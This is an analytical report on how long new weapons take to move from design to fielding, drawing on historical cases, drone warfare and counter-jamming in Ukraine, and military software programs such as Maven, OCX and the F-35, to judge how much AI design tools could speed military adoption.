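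The V-2 ballistic missile first flew successfully in October 1942 but was not used in attacks until September 1944. In between, missiles kept breaking up in the air, and engineers made a great many design changes while factories prepared for production. Germany fired about 3,000 V-2s over roughly seven months, each with a warhead of about a ton. British bombers dropped a greater weight of bombs, more than 4,800 tons, on Dortmund on a single day in March 1945. The V-2 was also too inaccurate to hit a target much smaller than a city. The attacks killed thousands of people, and many thousands more died as forced laborers in the factories and camps that supplied the program.

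The V-2 and the atomic bomb took similar amounts of time, and Germany built far more V-2s, but each atomic bomb was far more destructive. A few new weapons can matter if each one is powerful enough, but a missile with a one-ton conventional warhead has to hit accurately or arrive in large numbers. Most weapons that AI helps to design will probably have the same limitation as the V-2, so production and training will matter a great deal.

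### How much weight the cases can bear

The table gives approximate dates for the six weapons.

| Weapon | First working example or use | Effective use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | September 1916 | May 1940 | 24 years |
| Aircraft carrier | September 1918 | December 1941 | 23 years |
| Air defense radar | February 1935 | July 1940 | 5 years |
| Atomic bomb | July 1945 | August 1945 | 3 weeks |
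| Me 262 jet | July 1942 | Never on a large scale; first combat July 1944 | – |
| V-2 missile | October 1942 | Never decisive; first attacks September 1944 | – |

The gaps depend heavily on what counts as effective. If the tank became effective at Amiens in 1918, its gap shrinks from 24 years to two. Most of the longer gap fell in peacetime, when armies had small budgets and no battles to learn from. Radar and the bomb were developed under the threat or pressure of a major war, so it is hard to tell whether tanks took longer because they needed more organizational change or because nobody urgently needed them for most of the 1920s.

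Six cases are also very few, and historians chose them because they knew how they ended. Tanks and carriers became famous because they eventually worked, while weapons that never worked get less attention. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes the US Navy's rail gun, which used electricity to fire projectiles at hypersonic speed. The Navy spent about $500 million on it over 15 years and canceled it in 2021 because ships could not supply enough power and the barrels wore out quickly, which no change in doctrine or promotion would have fixed. In a study that included every canceled weapon, technology would probably account for more of the difficulty.

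The theories are also hard to test. Horowitz acknowledges that arguments about culture can become circular, since it is hard to know whether an organization can adopt something until it has tried. In his book's case study of suicide terrorism, he uses a terrorist group's age to measure its flexibility, but critics writing for H-Diplo | ISSF argued that size would be a better measure.

Even a well-documented case can have two causes. Rosen attributes the improvement of American submarines in the Second World War largely to replacing cautious commanders with younger, more aggressive ones. But the submarines' main torpedo also ran too deep and often failed to explode, so even aggressive commanders sank few ships with it, and the Navy did not fully fix its faults until late 1943.

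These cases are good evidence that long delays after invention can happen and that money and organization can cause them, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often such delays happen or how long the next one will be.

### Steckler's eight barriers to military AI

In an August 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler looks for the same problems in today's American military, using autonomous drones as the main example. Steckler served as an Army aviation officer and interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, industry and universities. Steckler doesn't say how many people were interviewed or how they were chosen, and the study's notes cite only seven of them. The study's eight categories of barriers are therefore best read as an informed practitioner's list. Steckler judges how easily each barrier might be overcome but gives no numerical scores.

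| Barrier | Example | Expected effect of a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry enough computing power for full autonomy | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Culture | Army aviators treated drones as helpers for helicopters | Resistance at first, then rapid change |
| Bureaucracy | Two separate offices managed one drone purchase | Faster decisions |
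| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Among the first barriers to fall |
| Industry | American drone makers depend on Chinese batteries and rare earths | Higher output, but shortages of parts persist |
| Testing | An uncrewed helicopter took six years from first flight to clearance | Faster tests, with some minimum of safety |
| Integration | Units received new drones without new doctrine | Still very complex |
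| Human oversight | Clearance to fire could take up to an hour in Afghanistan | Some delay remains |

Steckler saw the best-developed example firsthand. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force paired Apache attack helicopters with drones. A former commander put the pair's mission success at up to 95 percent, compared with 80 percent when they operated alone. The Army later placed Apaches and Shadow drones under the same command, but mainly to give helicopter pilots a second view of the battlefield. Some units deployed without their Shadows, yet the Army kept the pairing until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

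The Army's pairing of Shadow drones with Apache helicopters resembles the British navy's early use of carriers to help battleships, but the Army's equipment was also a problem. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Steckler thinks the pairing needed a drone designed for that job. A faster design process could have provided one if the Army had listened to the pilots who knew what was wrong.

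Steckler expects total war to lower most of the barriers, while Rosen finds that wartime innovation is difficult and often late. Both can be right if war removes the resistance to change but leaves little time to learn. Steckler notes that the United States had two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War, and warns that the next war might not allow that. Troops in Iraq waited years before the Pentagon began its rapid purchase of mine-resistant trucks, and hundreds of people died because of the delay.

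Ukraine's F-16 fighters are a more recent wartime example. The United States agreed in May 2023 that Ukraine could have them, and Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterward. The first jets arrived in August 2024. Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently, and had crashes linked to pilot error during that time. The F-16 first flew in 1974, so none of the delay was due to design work.

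## Wartime observation: drones and jamming in Ukraine

Ukrainian workshops were changing their small drones every few months while Ukrainian pilots were learning to fly a fighter from the 1970s. Most of the drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot wearing video goggles steers into a target. They cost a few hundred dollars each and need no missile range or shipyard, so they show how quickly a weapon can reach troops when the stages after design are short.

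### From a jammed drone to a working one

An ordinary first-person-view (FPV) drone depends on radio for its commands and video. Enemy troops can jam it by transmitting noise on the same frequencies, which makes it crash or miss. Pilots report the jamming to the manufacturer, whose engineers can move to another frequency, write software that hops between frequencies, or add a guidance mode that follows the target after the pilot loses the signal. The new parts or code then have to reach the units. The *adaptation cycle* is the time from the enemy's countermeasure until troops have a working response.

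Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* draws on 38 interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers and with Australian specialists. In 2023, FPV drones mostly used the 868 and 915 megahertz bands. Over the next two years, their frequencies spread across a range from 300–400 megahertz up to 1,200, so jamming crews needed far more equipment to cover them all, and gaps in jamming coverage remain along the front. Makers also moved from analog to digital video. Anyone with a receiver on the right frequency could watch the analog picture and see where the drone was going.

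### Fiber-optic drones

A fiber-optic drone has no radio link to jam, because its commands and video travel through a glass fiber about as thin as a hair that it trails behind it. Armies have steered anti-tank missiles by wire for decades. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that fiber-optic drones are also harder to detect. However, the spool adds weight, and the fiber can snap.

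Russia was the first to use fiber-optic drones, starting in spring 2024 according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. According to Russian sources cited in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat* (2024), the best-known model was first used in combat on August 13, 2024, in Russia's Kursk region, which Ukrainian troops had just invaded. Both dates could be right if Russia tried other models in the spring. The head of the company that makes the best-known model said that its fiber broke once or twice in every ten launches.

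The drones were very effective in Kursk, where they monitored Ukrainian supply roads. The Atlantic Council reports that the drones contributed to Ukraine losing 25 percent more vehicles there than Russia did.

Kyiv at first saw no need for fiber-optic drones, according to CEPA. By November 2024, about three months after the attacks in Kursk began, a Ukrainian company was preparing its first batch for the army, UNITED24 Media reports. But the Russian maker announced serial production that same month, and Russia kept its lead in numbers for some time. More than 30 Ukrainian companies eventually made fiber-optic drones. In September 2026, *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that these drones made up 70 percent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth.

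Going from the first reported use in Kursk to that 70 percent share took about 25 months. Even if design had taken all of the first three months, instant design would have made the process only 1.14 times faster. The calculation is rough, because the National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces and engineers kept improving the drones. Still, most of the time seems to have gone into deciding that the drones were necessary and then making enough of them.

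Countermeasures also took a long time. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's fiber-optic drones dodge jamming, but Ukraine hunts them* describes Ukrainian efforts to find the drones by their heat and sound. The fiber can also help defenders, because it glints in sunlight and can lead them back to the pilot. A Ukrainian pilot told The Kyiv Independent that crews should therefore change position more often. Chapple's *'Smart Barbed Wire'* reported in October 2026 that Ukraine was using a fence-like device that snags and cuts the fibers, more than two years after the drones appeared in Kursk. Until then, soldiers had relied largely on physical protection and on shooting the drones down.

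### How long a cycle takes

No one has systematically measured adaptation cycles in Ukraine. The published figures are mostly expert estimates, and they measure different things. The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that new battlefield technology was replaced after about seven months in service in 2022, five or six months in 2023, three or four months in 2024, and four to six weeks by early 2025.

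Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the research organization CNA, put the cycle for new drones and defenses against them at two weeks to three months, according to CEPA. The war correspondent David Kirichenko told CEPA that it typically took a few months and sometimes a few weeks. Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) estimates that Russian changes follow Ukrainian innovations by three to six months. Ruzic's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (2026) says that the Russian maker of the Lancet, a drone that circles before diving on its target, makes smaller upgrades within weeks when operators report a weakness.

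Much of the disagreement probably arises because the estimates mix small changes with large ones.

| Change | Approximate time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New code, frequency or minor part | Weeks | Upgrades to the Lancet |
| New hardware for the first units | Months | Ukraine's first batch of fiber-optic drones |
| New hardware for most units | A year or more | Fiber-optic drones in the National Guard |

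The fall in The Strategist's figures may therefore partly reflect small changes becoming more common. Fiber-optic drones have been in use for more than two years and are still spreading, so four to six weeks can't be the normal life of an important innovation.

### What jamming did to American guided weapons

Ukraine's American weapons were much harder to change. The Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, hit its target more than half the time in early 2023, but within months Russian jamming had reduced that to less than 10 percent. TURDEF, a Turkish defense news site, takes these figures from a Washington Post report on confidential Ukrainian assessments. According to the same report, reprinted in the Sun Journal, Russia also jammed the guidance of HIMARS rockets, and Ukraine stopped using some types of Western weapon. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* describes leaked US documents suggesting that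 jamming also affected the JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a GPS-guided one.

At the earlier hit rate, 1,000 Excalibur shells would hit more than 500 targets, but at the later rate they would hit fewer than 100. Completely fixing the guidance would have increased hits as much as a fivefold increase in production, which is a good argument that design can be the slow step.

Ukraine had to ask the Pentagon for upgrades, which took from months to about a year. Boeing improved the JDAM's resistance to jamming fairly soon. The Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb, a GPS-guided bomb on a rocket motor, reached Ukraine in early 2024 and performed badly under jamming. An upgraded version was ready only about a year later. A drone maker can put a different radio into next week's drones, but the maker of a guided shell has to redesign a receiver that must survive being fired from a gun, test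 it, and then replace or modify shells already in storage. AI could shorten the redesign. Earlier testing against realistic jamming, which DOT&E has requested for PrSM, might prevent some of the problem.

### Why Ukraine could move so fast

Ruzic attributes Ukraine's speed mainly to its institutions. Civilian charities can pay for urgent equipment within days. Brave1, a government program for defense technology, moves commercial products into combat within weeks. Developers work close to units and send them new software during the fighting. Small companies, volunteers and soldiers work together much more closely than American contractors and troops usually do.

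CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager* describes how two volunteer software engineers built an AI program in 2022 that helped a Ukrainian army unit find camouflaged targets. They worked directly with the soldiers and had it in use within weeks. CSIS says Pentagon software routinely takes years, even without AI, for reasons including slow budgets, limited access to military networks and too little contact with users.

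Commercial parts helped because engineers could buy a new radio or camera without waiting for a military supplier. Low prices also made failure tolerable. If a drone costs a few hundred dollars, an army can accept a broken fiber-optic cable in one launch out of ten and fix the problem in a later batch.

The government also changed its rules. In 2023 it allowed drone makers a profit of up to 25 percent, which gave them money to expand. It also sped up approvals, gave units money to buy drones themselves and later set up an online marketplace where the units could order them. Even so, *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) found that units often came up with new defenses against drones faster than formal procurement could respond. The study, for the French research institute Ifri, draws on interviews with soldiers, companies and officials.

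Some of the old delays remained. One inventor told The Strategist that a mobile workshop for repairing drones, developed in early 2023, took nine months to certify, although the inventors had written the certification criteria themselves. By The Strategist's figures, a typical new technology would have been introduced and become obsolete in that time.

### Millions of drones and Chinese parts

Ukraine also raised its drone output very quickly. The table combines figures from Molloy, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026), and OSW (2025), a Polish research institute. The figures for FPV deliveries come from The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*.

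| Year | Drones of all types made in Ukraine | FPV drones delivered to its forces |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 5,000 | – |
| 2023 | 800,000 | – |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | About 1.2 million |
| 2025 | 4 to 4.5 million | 3 million |
| 2026 | 7 million planned | – |

In July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was already making 10 million drones a year and aimed for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Some official figures are for what factories could make with enough funding. For example, *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026) puts capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year, well over twice the number delivered in 2025.

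Money is one reason for the growth. OSW reports that the 2025 budget set aside about $18.5 billion for drones made in Ukraine, and that lawmakers added about $5 billion in July. Deliveries have grown more slowly than orders. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the ministry's purchasing agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. Part of that gap is probably the normal wait between order and delivery.

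Ukraine still depends on China for many drone parts. ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones* quotes an estimate that Ukrainian companies now do the final assembly of 99 percent of the country's drones, whereas almost all used to arrive complete from China. But RUSI (2025) finds that Chinese flight controllers, motors and sensors are everywhere, and that China dominates production of the permanent magnets inside the motors. Tax rules can make this dependence harder to reduce. According to The Kyiv Independent, Ukraine exempted imported drone parts from value-added tax and customs duties, while a Ukrainian motor maker complained that it still had to pay them.

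Russia planned to make 2 million FPV drones and 30,000 long-range drones and decoys in 2025, according to Ukrainian intelligence cited by The Kyiv Independent. Russia's production, like Ukraine's, reportedly depended heavily on Chinese components. China could therefore slow either army's production by restricting exports, however good that army's engineers were.

### Short-lived advantages

Russia has adapted too, which limits how much Ukraine gains from each improvement. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a RUSI study, describes Ukraine's "wall of drones", which lets it attack Russian forces across a belt about 30 kilometers deep. Russia reduced this advantage by copying the tactics and hunting Ukrainian drone pilots. Watling, who visited Ukrainian units for the study, thinks Ukraine's reliance on drones also made its army more predictable.

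The contest over long-range drones has followed a similar course. Ukraine developed cheap interceptor drones, some costing less than $2,000, to bring down Russia's slow propeller-driven attack drones. Russia then introduced faster ones with jet engines. In December 2026, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said that his forces were now shooting down 80 percent of the jet-powered drones but that the remaining 20 percent were still a very serious problem (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). Russia appears to be responding with more drones. Zelensky said that Russian documents showed plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and similar weapons in 2027 (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*).

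Some of the most effective countermeasures need no new weapon. On February 1, 2026, SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet service. The Institute for the Study of War found that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply routes at longer ranges. Russian forces started looking for substitutes and were already using networks of drones that relay one another's signals.

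### What the drone war shows about AI

So far, AI has done more to help drones in flight than to speed up their design. Kostiuk and colleagues found that most AI at the front performs narrow tasks, such as recognizing a target or steering a drone in the last part of its attack, while people keep control of decisions to kill. Steckler reports that most FPV drones are still only as effective as their pilots. The best object-detection models that fit on such small devices perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions.

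Ruzic describes a more autonomous drone, the Bumblebee, which can finish an attack by itself and had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025. But Molloy reports that Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month that year, so 1,000 flights were about half a percent of one month's total.

None of the four features Ruzic uses to explain Ukraine's speed is a design tool. This somewhat supports the bottleneck view, because Ukraine got much faster by changing how it paid for, approved and delivered weapons. It doesn't prove that design tools would add little, because once Ukraine had shortened the other stages, design probably took up a larger share of the remaining time. By Amdahl's law, faster design would then save proportionally more.

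Suppose a software fix takes two weeks, half of which is engineering work. An AI tool that made that work ten times faster would cut the total to less than eight days, a 1.8-fold speedup. If a hardware change takes six months, only one of which is spent on design, the same tool would save less than a month, a 1.18-fold speedup. These durations are invented, but they suggest that AI design tools would help most with the changes that are already fastest. Russia could use similar tools, in which case both sides would lose their advantages sooner.

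### Missiles, aircraft and ships

Ruzic calls Ukraine's system "not transferable as a peacetime model," because it depends on a threat to the country's survival. Under that threat, people accept risks and suspend rules they would defend in peacetime. Other countries could still copy parts of it, such as placing engineers with units and tying contracts to performance in combat.

Watling is cautious for a different reason. In 2025 Ukraine relied on drones partly to make up for shortages of soldiers and other weapons along a long front. NATO armies are preparing to retake lost territory in a possible war with Russia, and would begin with fresher troops and a wider range of equipment, so they may need different weapons and tactics.

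The amount of feedback also differs greatly between weapons. An army that uses 200,000 drones a month sees thousands of failures every week. The US Army had fewer than 100 PrSMs in 2026, and a single reliability test could use more than 20. An engineer with an excellent design tool would still learn slowly from so few shots. The Lancet, at $30,000 to $35,000 each, falls between the two. Russia had fired about 2,800 by mid-2024, and its engineers could use the results to improve the next production run.

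Some of Ukraine's methods can work for aircraft and ships, because crews can change a jammer, a radio or its software without rebuilding the whole machine. Engines, hulls and ejection seats will still need years of work. A navy can also choose weapons that are easier to change. Kostiuk and colleagues describe how Ukraine, which had almost no conventional warships, used uncrewed boats to push back a much stronger Russian fleet and protect its own export routes. The boats did not give Ukraine control of the sea, and Kostiuk and colleagues see them as a complement to conventional naval weapons.

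## Deployed software: where design and fielding nearly coincide

A *software-defined capability* is a military function that new code can change on equipment already in service, such as an aircraft, radio or laptop. When a Ukrainian engineer sends new code to drones at the front, for example, no factory has to build anything. Copying the code costs almost nothing, and a network can deliver it in minutes. In the hypothetical 144-month program, production and training took 30 months. A software update needs no production time, and training may take an afternoon if the screen looks much the same. Design then makes up a larger share of the total, so faster design should help more than it would for a missile.

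### The steps that remain

Security officials still have to authorize new code for a military network. Engineers have to connect it to older systems, which may store the same information in different formats, and test the combination. A tool that recognizes vehicles needs current pictures of those vehicles. Users have to learn the tool and then trust it enough to act on its output. The warship captain who put off an AI update during the Houthi fighting did not have that trust. Steckler expects software-only AI tools to be simpler to build and spread than drones, but to run into technical limits, institutional inertia and integration problems too.

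An Army experiment gives an idea of how much security approval matters. *The Make-or-Buy Line has Moved* (Green, 2026) describes a pilot program that gave a few hundred soldiers and civilians access to AI agents, which can plan and carry out multi-step tasks. Over two weekends, Green built a prototype that lets other AI tools search about 60,000 pages of procurement law and policy. The prototype took less than 20 hours of Green's attention and about $1,700 of AI use. A standard cost model estimated that the same work would take 6,000 to 7,000 hours, or more than a year for a team of four.

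That is a 300-fold saving in labor, but the baseline is generous to the AI agents. The model's estimate works out to about one and a half lines of code per hour, and Green did not compare the result with a real team's. Green also worked in a development environment that the Army had already accredited. If the tool had needed its own authorization, and that had taken 12 months (the low end of Kane and Chaudhry's range), the team of four would have finished in about 24 months and Green in a little over 12, a twofold speedup. On those assumptions, the existing accreditation saved about as much time as the AI agents did.

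### Cyber operations and electronic warfare

Cyber operations probably have the shortest path from design to use, since both the tool and its target are software. But an attacker still needs access to the target's network, knowledge of how it works and permission to act, and a tool may stop working when the defender updates a program. Defenders can send a patch to thousands of office computers within hours, though patching computers inside weapons or on isolated networks usually takes longer. Governments publish very little about how long any of this takes, so cyber's speed is inferred from the nature of the work rather than from measured times.

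Electronic warfare equipment needs an extra step because it deals with physical signals. A warning receiver on an aircraft compares incoming radar signals with a stored library of known radars, and a jammer uses a similar library to choose its response. If an enemy radar starts transmitting in a new way, someone first has to record the signal. Analysts then work out what it is, programmers write a new library entry, testers check it, and ground crews load it onto the aircraft.

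AI could greatly shorten the analysis and programming, but it can't supply missing recordings. Testing is hard to skip because a bad entry could make a jammer ignore a real threat or interfere with a friendly radar. New code also can't make an antenna receive frequencies it wasn't built for.

### Maven and other wartime tools

The best public figures for AI in deployed military software come from Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps American staff find and process targets. Steckler, citing an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, reports that staff used to process fewer than 100 targets a day. Computer vision, which detects objects in images, raised the number to 1,000. The number reached 5,000 after Maven integrated Claude, Anthropic's language model, which streamlined the operators' work.

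The fivefold gain from Claude came on top of Maven, a system the Pentagon had been developing since 2017. Maven already had users, data and access to classified networks, so the language model could be added without first securing these. A new targeting system built around the same model would have needed many of the steps already completed for Maven.

US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Processing fewer than 100 targets a day could not have sustained that rate for long, so computer vision may have removed a real limit. But 1,000 processed targets a day was already almost three times the average number struck. By then the limit was probably aircraft, munitions or commanders' decisions, unless most processed targets were unsuitable or the busiest days were far above the average. Processing 5,000 a day may have saved staff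 time without adding many strikes.

Steckler goes further and argues that faster targeting did not bring strategic success. The American and Israeli bombing of Iran struggled to produce good results, and in Vietnam the number of sorties and bombs had also been a poor measure of success. Steckler accepts that AI increased the speed and scale of the strikes on Iran. A campaign can fail even when its tools reach users quickly and work as promised, so this objection applies more to claims about AI's military value than to those about fielding speed.

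The daily figures don't show how many of the targets were correct either. Maven identified objects less accurately than human analysts in the 2024 evaluation, and a faster system can pass on more mistakes if people have less time to check each target. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics made a similar point at a Washington hearing in September. The next tools may leave even less time for checking. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) also reports concerns about how powerful such AI agents are and how to govern them.

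Other wartime tools spread because the people who needed them were close to those who could build them. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes technologists who worked during the Iran war beside the staff of U.S. Transportation Command, which moves American troops and supplies. They produced an impressive number of prototypes, but the number still in use a year later would be a better measure of fielding uplift.

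In *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, Seck (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations command, credited an AI tool with saving many aircraft in the same war. Conley said necessity had pushed the service to apply machine-learning tools that were already available. If so, the delay before the war was in deciding to use the tools, and faster design would not have shortened it.

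### OCX: 13 years of work on a control system

The Space Force wanted the Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX) to replace the ground system that controls the GPS satellites. OCX was mostly software and needed no missile range or new production line, yet it was one of the slowest American programs of its time. GAO reports that the Space Force ended it in April 2026, after more than 13 years of development and at a cost of more than $7 billion. U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026) puts the cost at about $6.27 billion as of January. GAO's figure may be higher because GAO often adjusts costs for inflation.

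The contractor, Raytheon, delivered a first part for launching and testing satellites in 2017. The Space Force accepted the main part in July 2025, but only after issuing several waivers. According to GAO's annual assessment, OCX still did not meet a requirement for keeping GPS time accurate, and engineers had not yet fixed how it corrected drift in the satellites' clocks. The fault is serious because a receiver calculates its position from how long signals take to arrive, and a timing error of a millionth of a second corresponds to about 300 meters.

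Testers then tried previously untested functions, such as maneuvering satellites, and found more faults. Some affected cybersecurity and others M-code, the jam-resistant military signal. When engineers ran OCX with the wider GPS system, they found problems that the U.S. Space Force said would have put existing military and civilian services at risk.

Officials blamed technical problems, inadequate systems engineering and the contractor's performance. All this happened even though OCX used DevSecOps, in which developers, security specialists and operators work together throughout, and continuously collected feedback from users. But OCX had to meet a fixed list of requirements, and its managers never chose a smaller set of functions to put into service first. They told GAO that choosing one so late in development would be going backwards.

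Meanwhile, OCX's delays had led the Space Force to improve the old control system in small steps for ten years. In late 2025, it compared finishing OCX with further upgrading the old system and judged OCX much riskier. But canceling OCX left the Space Force with a system that can't fully use some of the most advanced features of satellites already in orbit.

OCX is partial evidence against the bottleneck view, since much of the delay came from writing and fixing the product. AI agents that write code might have fixed the known faults much sooner. But software made up only about 41 percent of OCX's estimated cost, and engineers would have had to retest each repaired version with the rest of GPS. Military users also need new receivers. The Navy does not plan to start operational testing of its new receiver card on a destroyer until May 2027, so a working OCX would not have helped every ship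 immediately.

### The F-35: finished jets waiting for code

The F-35 fighter is getting a set of new capabilities, called Block 4, that depends on a new computer and related equipment, called Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3). GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) found that Block 4 was more than $6 billion over its original estimate and at least five years late. The program plans to reduce Block 4's scope to deliver some capabilities sooner. KERA News (2025) gives 2031 as the new completion date.

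The Pentagon refused to accept F-35s with the TR-3 upgrade for about a year because the software was not ready. It lifted the pause in 2024, after Lockheed Martin completed an interim version good enough for training. The Pentagon was still withholding $5 million per jet until the new F-35s could fly in combat (Losey, 2024, *US has accepted 36 upgraded F-35s since lifting delivery pause*). The pause contributed to late deliveries, which averaged 238 days behind schedule in 2024, up from 61 the year before.

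Those jets went a long time without combat-ready software. The Aviationist's *DOT&E Says No Combat-Capable TR-3-Configured F-35s Were Delivered in FY2025* (2026) cites the Pentagon test office's finding that the military had received no combat-capable TR-3 jets by the end of September 2025. In June 2026, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report* reported that TR-3 jets still could not fly in combat.

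The delay also lowered the whole fleet's readiness. According to Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026), American F-35s could perform all their assigned missions 25 percent of the time in fiscal 2025, down from 38 percent in fiscal 2021. Air Force officials blamed this partly on new jets with late software, and also on corrosion and a shortage of parts.

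Lockheed Martin was completing jets before their software was ready. If AI had helped it finish reliable software in 2024, dozens of those jets could have become usable in combat without any increase in production. This is one of the clearest examples of how faster design could lead almost directly to faster fielding, provided the AI tools also helped find faults in flight.

Older jets, however, need new equipment before they can run the new code, so software that is free to copy can still take years to spread through a fleet. *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades* (Satam, 2026) describes the first conversions of F-35Bs, the version that can land vertically, at a US Navy depot. The United States has more than 800 F-35s, according to GAO, and mechanics will have to convert every older one that is to get Block 4. Foreign buyers have to do the same. *Snapshot* (Thomas,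 2026) found that less than 30 percent of Britain's F-35Bs had the configuration for Block 4.

Late flight software can delay a system even when software accounts for little of the cost. On a new missile-warning satellite, software makes up about 5 percent of the estimated cost. The payload's flight software fell behind after tests revealed many anomalies, and the subcontractor hired more testers and had them work around the clock. A satellite's maker has good reason to find such faults before launch, because nobody can send a technician to repair the satellite in orbit.

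### How weapon programs build software

Most high-cost American programs have adopted at least some modern software methods, in which developers release small pieces often and adjust them to users' needs. GAO counted 51 such programs in its 2026 assessment, down from 55 a year earlier. A larger share used helpful practices such as user feedback. But fewer than half used a "software factory," a shared set of tools that lets developers, users and managers work together every day. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, had recommended software factories in 2018.

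Only 4 of 19 middle-tier programs had completed the recommended cybersecurity assessments, or planned to, before moving to another procedure. Delaying these assessments saves time at first, but engineers then have to fix any weaknesses in a nearly finished system.

The Pentagon's *software acquisition pathway* allows programs to develop and release code in short cycles. In March 2025, the Secretary of Defense made it the preferred route for all software in weapon programs. In GAO's 2026 assessment, three of the programs under review were using it, up from none the year before. One was the XM30 infantry fighting vehicle, which uses it for functions beyond the software its contractors are already building. The other two, a missile-warning ground system and a new generation of military GPS receivers, had each spent five years in the middle tier without finishing.

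Those three programs joined the pathway too recently to show whether it saves time. The 48 programs that use modern methods on other pathways face a different obstacle, because the Pentagon generally sets their requirements on the assumption that they can be fixed in advance. A team that can write a new function in a day gains little if it needs months to get permission to change the requirements.

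### Features of the fast cases

Fast fielding seems more likely when the software is separate from hardware that could kill its users if it failed, when engineers already have a way to deliver updates, and when users can reject a bad release and keep working with the old one.

| Software | Separate from critical hardware? | Existing update channel? | Can users reject a bad release? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
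| Claude in Maven | Largely | Yes | Probably, by returning to the earlier workflow | In wartime use |
| Upgrades to the old GPS control system | No | Yes | Yes, one small step at a time | Ten years of successful upgrades |
| OCX | No | No, it replaced the whole system | Yes, but only by giving up most of the new functions | Canceled |
| F-35 TR-3 | No | Only for jets with the new equipment | Yes, but new jets then sit unused | No combat use as of June 2026 |

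The two GPS control systems are the most useful comparison because they control the same satellites, and a mistake in either could disrupt navigation around the world. Despite that risk, the old system kept improving. Separating software from critical hardware therefore helps, but it may not be essential if each change is small enough to test and reverse. The comparison is imperfect because the old system's upgrades were less ambitious than OCX and still don't provide everything OCX promised.

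Being able to reject a release matters for speed as well as safety. A planning officer who dislikes a new app can close it, so its developers can release it early. The F-35's buyers had to choose between refusing a finished aircraft and accepting one that could only train pilots. They also had weak financial leverage. GAO found that Lockheed Martin could deliver a jet up to 60 days late and still earn part of its bonus for on-time delivery.

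The Space Force now wants to make continuous software updates a routine part of running GPS. DefenseScoop's *Space Systems Command eyes mid-2028 for GPS sustainment upgrade contract* (2026) describes a planned five-year contract that would combine maintenance of the ground system with constant development of new software. The Space Force expects to award it in mid-2028, more than two years after canceling OCX. Until then, it can keep using Lockheed Martin's maintenance contract, which it has extended through 2028.

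## Early reports of AI in contracting, testing and factories

In December 2025, the US Navy announced that it would spend $448 million on software to speed up shipbuilding. The Shipbuilding Operating System, or Ship OS, uses tools from Palantir, the company behind the Maven targeting system, and the Navy is applying it to submarines first. Submarine yards are a good place to test the argument that AI will speed up the later stages too, because submarines are late partly because of a shortage of workers and parts.

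### Ship OS

Shipyards and their suppliers keep records in many separate databases, spreadsheets and emails. Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy Deploys Artificial Intelligence System* explains that Ship OS combines these data and tracks inventory, machine capacity and supplier performance, so managers can see shortages coming. *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (U.S. Navy, 2025) reports two results from trials. General Dynamics Electric Boat, one of the two yards that build submarines, cut the time to plan a production schedule from 160 hours of manual work to under 10 minutes. Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, which repairs submarines, cut its material reviews from weeks to less than an hour.

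The scheduling speedup was at least 960-fold, but it applied to a single task. *U.S. Submarine Industrial Base Cuts Delays by 40%* (Gossrow, 2026) reports that submarine construction took nearly 29 million hours of work in 2026. If planners had spent 160 hours on the schedule every week that year, they would have spent about 8,300 hours, or 0.03 percent of the total.

The software could save far more time than that. A yard that can redo its schedule in ten minutes can do so whenever a part arrives late, instead of sending welders to a compartment whose pipes haven't arrived. That saving would show up in submarine delivery dates, which the Navy's announcement doesn't include.

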